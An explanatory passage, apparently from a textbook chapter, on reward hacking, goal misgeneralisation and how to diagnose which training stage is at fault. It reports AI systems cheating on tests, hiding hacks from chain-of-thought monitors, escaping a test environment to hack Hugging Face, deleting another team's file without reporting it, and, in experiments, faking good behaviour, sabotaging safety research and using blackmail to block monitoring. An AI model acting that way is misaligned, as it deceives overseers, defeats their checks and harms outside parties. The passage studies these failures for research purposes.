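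When a system exploits its tests, the developer also loses a reliable measure of what the system can do. METR (2026) had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

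The estimate depends on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

A small example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if we leave those runs out. The way we count cheating therefore determines whether the model falls below, above or exactly at the 50% line for tasks of this length.

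None of the three methods shows what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve a task that it may have been able to solve honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out would be fair if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. Data on long tasks were already scarce. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

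METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it also says readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

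Attempts to exploit a test can also harm outsiders. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

METR found the visible cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour, which suggests that it would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but detected cheating would also fall if the developer had fixed the problem, so a low rate is hard to interpret. METR thinks that telling the two explanations apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers usually lack.

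### How often current models cheat

Several organisations now publish cheating rates for many models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for harmful behaviour, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covered 20 models in December 2026. The figures below for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's front page, and the rest come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

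| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be the result of a few scenarios. The order near the top is less certain. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. If Gray Swan added a 26th scenario in which Astra always cheated and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, Astra's average would rise to 4.6% and Opus would have the lower rate, at 3.9%.

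Twenty-five scenarios also can't represent every job people give to agents. If a model would cheat in one tenth of all the kinds of task it might meet, a random sample of 25 kinds would still have a 7% chance of including none in which it cheats. Gray Swan's scenarios are not a random sample of real work, so the true uncertainty is greater. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic they are.

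The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A single percentage therefore combines this with extracting the answers to a test, which is a rather different kind of bad behaviour.

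Other tests give very different figures. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also includes Claude Opus 5.5. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a cheating rate of 11% for that model, the lowest in the comparison. Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, and Grok reached 78%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 somewhat older models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, and the highest rate was 13.9%.

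Instructions may explain part of this variation. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the tendency to cheat. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects the rates it observes. A published rate therefore applies to a model given particular tasks and instructions, and a firm that wants to use the model for other work would do better to test it on that work.

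### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read it and flag signs of cheating. This is useful because a person can't realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often wrote plainly that they intended to subvert a task, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". It also found that penalising such thoughts didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent, so OpenAI recommended against applying strong training pressure to the reasoning.

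Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied whether a flawed reward is enough to make monitoring fail, even if nobody penalises the reasoning. They trained two copies of each of three open-weight language models on three tasks, one copy with the true reward and the other with a flawed one. Both copies received the same prompts, so a monitor could not tell from the prompt which copy it was monitoring.

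| Task | True reward | Flawed reward | Hack rate with the true reward | Hack rate with the flawed reward | Best monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Stay within the limit | Exceed the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Score two answers that people like equally | Score them equally | Prefer the one from a Gemini model | 0% | 93–100% | 0.04 |
| Write a program | Pass all ten tests | Pass at least one test and fail at least one | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.27 |

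The monitor read the task's intended goal, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer. On average, it flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit, then wrote up to three times the allowed number of words. In the judging task, the models rarely reasoned about which company's model had written an answer.

Yan and Hewitt used two scores for monitorability, both between 0 and 1. The simpler one is

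share flagged after flawed training × share not flagged after true training

A monitor that flagged half of all runs at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average in the experiments was 0.17, so by this measure the monitor did worse than random flagging. Random flagging would wrongly flag half of the honestly trained runs, whereas the monitor's errors were mainly runs it should have flagged but didn't.

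The other score allows for hacks that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model hacks 60% of the time after flawed training and 15% after true training. Three quarters of its hacks, (60 − 15)/60, are due to the flawed reward, so flagging three quarters of them is enough for a score of 1. A monitor that flagged 18% of the hacks and raised no false alarms would score 0.18/0.75 = 0.24. The average score in the experiments was 0.13.

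Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a more capable monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the two scores by only 0.12 and 0.09 on average, and the new monitor didn't catch more hacks in the judging task. The programming results varied a lot between training runs. Monitoring worked better when the reasoning included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for mistakes, than when the reasoning had shrunk to a few uninformative words.

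A real developer is unlikely to reward a model for doing the exact opposite of what the prompt asks, as the word-limit and judging rewards did. Yan and Hewitt therefore repeated the word-limit task without mentioning the limit in the prompt. Monitorability stayed low on average, although it rose for one of the three models, so the problem can appear even when the reward doesn't openly contradict the prompt.

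Counting the words in an answer would have exposed every hack in the first task, with no need to monitor the model's reasoning. But monitoring reasoning is most valuable for catching hacks that nobody has thought to check for, and here the reasoning usually contained no sign of the hack. OpenAI's results may have been more encouraging because subverting a test in a programming task often takes several steps that a model has to plan, while writing too much takes no planning. Neither study tested this explanation.

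### Training models to report their shortcuts

Developers can also train a model to mention its shortcuts, so that a reader can see them. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe experiments with prompts that hint at which answer will earn a reward, for example by saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. Models learned to give the hinted answer even when it was wrong, and usually wrote reasoning that defended it without admitting the hint's influence. Models that had first practised acknowledging such hints still learned to take the shortcut, but they almost always mentioned the hint, even when it was of a kind they had not practised on.

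This method requires someone to know roughly what the shortcuts look like, because the practice examples are all hints in a prompt. Yan and Hewitt tried to do without that knowledge. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a model on the reward as it is. Every ten steps, save its answers to 50 fixed prompts, together with their rewards.
2. Choose the five prompts whose rewards varied most, and ask another language model to propose eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
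3. Give each description to the original, untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. Train the original model again on the same reward. Show it the description in half of its attempts, but update it as though the description had not been there, so that it learns to mention the reward's preference without a reminder.

The monitor then flagged 85% of the hacks instead of 18%, and the two monitorability scores rose from 0.17 to 0.59 and from 0.13 to 0.37. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%. The monitor also raised more false alarms. In the judging task, for example, the true reward favoured a tie when people liked the answers equally, regardless of the answers' quality, and the monitor flagged models that had learned this correctly.

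The descriptions may be more useful than the monitor. A developer could learn from one of them, before training the model a second time, that the reward favoured Gemini's answer regardless of quality. The description of the programming reward correctly included that it favoured programs that fail at least one test, but left out that they also had to pass at least one. After the second round of training, some programs failed all ten tests and earned nothing. Yan and Hewitt's definition doesn't count these as hacks, so when the monitor correctly flagged the reasoning behind one of them as aiming at a faulty program, the flag counted as a false alarm.

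## Finding the stage at fault and checking the repair

Bad behaviour can show that something is wrong without showing which of the six stages between the intention and the behaviour is at fault. Repairing the wrong stage can be useless or harmful. A better formula won't help if the code contains a reversed sign, and more training makes the behaviour worse if the formula favours it.

### Three questions about a bad result

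The developer takes a situation in which the system behaved badly and writes down what the system did and what it should have done. The developer then asks three questions to narrow down the fault.

1. Which of the two behaviours scores better on the objective as run, meaning on the numbers that the training or search procedure received? If the bad behaviour does, go to question 2. If the wanted behaviour does, the optimiser failed to find or learn it, so go to question 3.
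2. Which scores better on the objective as written, worked out by hand or with separate code? If the wanted behaviour does, suspect the code, the data or the learned model that produces the scores. If the bad behaviour does, suspect the written objective.
3. Does the system behave badly only in conditions that differ from those in training? If so, suspect generalisation, which is how a system extends what it has learned to new cases. If it also behaves badly in training, suspect the search, which may have stopped too early or had too little feedback.

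Here are three ways the courier firm could end up with a bad plan instead of C. Each braking event counts as 3 minutes, and lower scores are better.

| What happens | Scores as run | Scores as written | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's planning software recommends A | A 60, C 50 | A 60, C 50 | The search |
| The software subtracts the braking term instead of adding it, and recommends A | A 0, C 50 | A 60, C 50 | The code |
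| Drivers turn off their sensors | D 28, C 50 | D 28, C 50 | The written objective |

The top two cases look identical on the road, and only the scores tell them apart.

Scoring plan D on the actual figures tests the formula separately from the measurements. The formula ranks D last on those figures, so the fault is in the braking record. If the firm had counted each event as only 1 minute, D would score 42 on the actual figures and still beat C's 50. The formula and the record would then both be wrong, and fixing the sensors would not be enough.

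*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a clear case where the written objective was at fault. A small model learned to answer questions about charts, with a reward that depended only on the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Both the written objective and the code that implemented it gave full reward to a wrong answer in the right format, so neither a bug nor a poor search caused the problem. Rewards that took the answer into account gave at least four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

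The answers to the three questions only suggest which stage is at fault. To confirm it, the developer has to change that stage, leave the others alone and train again.

### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

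Collecting the coin earns 10 and missing it earns 0, so the wanted behaviour scores higher on the objective as run. The agent reached the coin reliably in training and failed only when the coin had moved. The sequence therefore points to generalisation. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They point out that a system with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, as plan D does, whereas their agent scores poorly.

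They confirmed the diagnosis by changing the training levels but not the reward. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels made the agent much less likely to miss it in the tests.

The number of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent that runs through a level may hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. It also proposes a repair in which the agent keeps learning in the new levels without reward information. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the repaired agent went back for the coin.

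It is also hard to tell which goal a system has learned. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for getting a coin, and trained it using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor kept moving right and went through all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

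In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. A designer can cause this kind of mistake by rewarding a means to the goal, such as collecting keys, but these designers had rewarded only opening chests.

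### Does a correct objective teach the right goal?

Researchers often use "outer misalignment" for a gap between what people want and the written objective, and "inner misalignment" for a gap between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues. Plan D is an example of outer misalignment, and the coin agent's failure is an example of inner misalignment.

The case for treating outer misalignment as the main problem is that many known failures fit it. The boat that looped in the harbour, the cyclist that rode in circles and the cars that stopped on the slip road all scored well on the rewards their designers had written. Better training can't help in such cases, because it makes a system better at getting the wrong result. Designers can also inspect and correct a written objective much more easily than what a neural network has learned.

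Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how a correct objective might not be enough. A learning algorithm, which they call the base optimiser, searches through possible models for one that scores well. That model might itself search through possible plans using an objective of its own, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser. The two objectives have to lead to similar behaviour in training, or the algorithm would have picked another model, but they can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

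Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make a similar argument without assuming that the model searches for anything. They define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that it would do the task well after a little further training, but its behaviour must instead look like competent pursuit of some other goal.

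In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and learned to follow the bot. The researchers then swapped the expert for a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing reward, although it could see its rewards. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. They count this as a failure of capability. It did less harm because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, while one that competently follows the wrong bot scores well below zero.

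The same thing can happen without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were correct, but they also fit a rule of always asking a question first.

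More varied training fixed one of their other cases. An agent in a grid world had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer tests after the monsters had gone, while one trained on 100-step episodes did not. This repair is easy once the designer knows how training differs from use, but designers often don't know that.

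### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Some researchers question whether we should expect a system to pursue its reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward changes a system by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it. The robot may later work out that the button causes these changes, but it has no history of acting to get the button pressed, so it has no particular reason to seize the button.

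Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the most reward, but only if the system tries everything often enough, and a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

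Turner's essay uses "reward optimiser" narrowly, to mean a system that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test isn't necessarily a reward optimiser, because it may have learned only that this is how to finish such tasks. The essay also deals with only one family of learning algorithms and leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model. That question matters now because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins.

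In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models act on what they believe their grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a Python loop and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the other copy's documents, the two preferences are swapped. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. If the copy trained to believe that graders reward the style uses it 70% of the time, and the other copy uses it 20% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

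Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed near zero. Late in the run, whether the model broke a promise to a supervisor also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

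These results make it harder to argue that trained models are indifferent to reward, but they don't refute Turner's claim, which is only that reward doesn't become the main thing a system values. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since both kinds of model would follow a flawed grader against the developer's wishes.

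### Objectives that training misses

Maier and colleagues object to what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that does as well as possible on its objective over all the cases it will meet in use. They point out that this is true only if approximation, estimation and optimisation errors are all exactly zero, which never happens in practice. They consider estimation error the most serious because it changes the objective. For example, the coin agent's designers wanted it to do well on every possible level, but training scored it only on levels with the coin at the end. Far more policies do well on those levels than on all levels.

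Maier and colleagues infer that developers need to limit how hard they optimise general-purpose systems, since nobody can tell in advance when such a gap becomes dangerous. Their argument is weak on the size of the gap. A single misclassified picture or a forecast that is ten seconds out would falsify the assumption, but neither means that the model is pursuing some other goal. The argument establishes that there is always some error, but not how often that error amounts to competently pursuing the wrong goal.

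### Treating the objective as evidence

Stuart Russell's answer to all this is that a machine shouldn't take any fixed objective as final. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that it should be uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, applies this idea to written rewards. The designer writes a reward with certain conditions in mind, and the system assumes only that the reward leads to good behaviour in those conditions:

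P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward leads to)

Here β is how reliably designers choose well. The system infers a probability for each possible true reward from the written reward, then plans cautiously where those rewards differ.

Suppose the courier firm had only plans A, B and C in mind when it wrote its formula. The system considers two possible true objectives, one that counts recorded braking events and one that counts actual ones. They agree on all three plans, so the formula is no evidence for one over the other, and the system gives each a probability of 50%.

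| Plan | Cost if recorded events matter | Cost if actual events matter | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 28 | 70 | 49 | 70 |

A system that minimises the average cost still chooses D, so uncertainty alone doesn't protect the firm here. A system that minimises the worst cost chooses C. It could also ask the manager, who would settle the matter at once.

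The method depends on the system's list of possible true objectives. If no objective on the list covers unrecorded braking, the system won't treat D as uncertain. The method also requires information about which conditions the designer had in mind. A system that always prepares for the worst will also reject some plans that are both new and good.

de Font Reaulx develops a related view in a set of slides, where a hidden quantity determines what is valuable and reward signals are observations of it. Other information can then change a system's values too. Someone who wants a doughnut and reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, without having had any new experience of eating one.

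### The labels overlap

The same failure can fit several of these descriptions. If the courier firm's written objective refers to "recorded braking events", plan D results from a fault in the written objective. If it refers to "braking events" and a programmer entered missing readings as zero, the fault is in the code. The drivers' behavior and the repair are the same in both cases.

We could also argue about which stage was at fault in the coin agent's case. Its reward was correct, but someone chose to put every coin at the end of the level, and we could regard the training levels as part of the specification. Langosco and colleagues come close to this view when they write that more varied environments may be needed "to specify" the intended behaviour. If we define specification broadly enough, every failure to generalise becomes a failure to specify, and inner misalignment disappears as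 a category.

Even people who use the terms define them differently. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, defines inner alignment as matching a mesa-optimiser's objective to the base optimiser's, so the term applies only to models that optimise. Maier and colleagues note that some writers use "inner misalignment" for any difference between the trained model and the best possible one. Under that definition, a model that forecasts deliveries slightly inaccurately is misaligned. Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralisation can occur without a mesa-optimiser and that their experiments don't demonstrate one. Turner would drop the division between inner and outer alignment and ask only how to develop good reasoning inside the system.

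The labels are still useful if they indicate what to change. Rewriting the coin agent's reward would have wasted time, because the reward was already right. More recorded trips with the sensors off would not have helped with plan D.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Two studies from Anthropic are a good test of these positions because they reach different results about what a model learns from flawed rewards. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to misbehave much more widely. As *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results, the models faked good behaviour, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, but when the training prompt said that hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked and the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

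Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway, such as exiting before the tests ran or recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack the tests did so nearly every time.

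The researchers then combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor. The ninth tested whether the model would use blackmail to block the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and the tenth tested whether it would frame a colleague for breaking the law when doing so would lead its firm to give it a larger role. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs that never learned to. With a prompt that permitted hacking, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

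The diagnostic questions have different answers for the hacks and for the blackmail. The hacks earned reward in training, so the fault behind them lies in the tests. Blackmail earned nothing in training and appeared only in new situations, which suggests the fault lies in generalisation. The permissive prompt changed what the model learned from the reward without changing the reward itself. This is hard to explain if a reward simply becomes the model's goal, and it fits Turner's account and that of Shah and colleagues better.

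Those who blame the written objective can reply that correcting the tests also works. Models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes had no hacks to learn and showed less misbehaviour. Preparing the model instead of the tests seems less reliable. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that training a model's character beforehand did not prevent it from learning to hack in flawed coding environments. Models also don't always need hints in the prompt to learn to hack. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four test games without being told to.

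The permissive prompt's reliability is less certain. According to Jose and Stastny, another replication outside Anthropic, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from the prompt in the models tested. One reader of that study was unsure how much to conclude from it because the error bars were fairly wide.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model readily hacked and gamed benchmarks, including in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But in situations that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and wouldn't try to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling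 it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they trained different models in different ways. The results may differ because the model in the later study had learned to treat hacking as normal in graded tasks, much as the permissive prompt had encouraged earlier models to do, but neither study tested this. In the terms of Shah and colleagues, the later model behaved as if its goal were to satisfy a grader whenever there was one. This goal is narrower than seeking reward everywhere, and it is consistent with what Højmark and colleagues found in OpenAI's model.

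This complicates question 3 of the diagnostic sequence, because a test is itself a condition that can change behaviour. The model that Qi and colleagues trained would look worse in an obvious test than in ordinary use, while a reward-seeking model that believes its grader rewards honesty would look better. A developer who suspects either should compare the model's behaviour in situations that differ only in whether it can tell it is being graded.

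### Repairs that pass their own test

Jose and Stastny also tried a repair that seemed to work by every direct check. They trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, instead of permitting hacking in the prompt. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had changed what the model said about hacking, but not the link between hacking and other bad behaviour.

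Højmark and colleagues used the same technique to give models beliefs about graders. The failure here doesn't undermine their results, because for their measurement a belief only has to affect what the model does next, which is less demanding than changing how it learns later.

A repair can also remove the fault it was meant to remove and cause another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied this in reward models, which often give higher scores to longer answers. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for length:

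new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

A token is a word or part of a word. At λ = 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points and a 100-token answer loses 4.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value. The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the shift.

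An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model adds points for length and for confidence to an answer's true quality.

| Answer | True quality | Points for length | Points for confidence | Reward before the repair | Reward after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Padded | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Overconfident | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Before the repair, the padded answer has the highest reward. Removing the points for length puts the overconfident answer first, so the true quality of the best-scoring answer falls from 4 to 2. Suppose the developer checks the repair on answers from the original model, which was hardly ever overconfident. Almost every comparison is then between a plain answer and a padded one. The old reward model got these wrong and the new one gets them right, so the repair looks like a complete success.

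Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results by what happens to the true reward and to the biases that the repair did not target.

| True reward | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that scores on a fixed test set can't, in general, distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. This is because the trained model moves towards answers that the set may not represent. None of the 30 published works they examined on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone instead of being replaced, though some of the repairs may well have worked.

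Their remedy is to optimise against the repaired reward and examine the resulting answers. They recommend doing this with at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as whether the answers are correct. Correctness is the most important of these measures because a list of known biases leaves out any that nobody has thought of, but it is also the hardest to assess for open-ended answers.

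The courier firm could make the same mistake. Suppose it stops paying for trips made with the sensors off. Those trips disappear, so the repair seems to have worked. But drivers might wrap the sensors in foam and finish in 29 minutes with 12 hard stops, only one of them recorded. This plan scores 32 on the recorded figures, much better than C's 50, but 65 on the actual ones, not much better than D. An audit of trips made under the new rule would reveal this.
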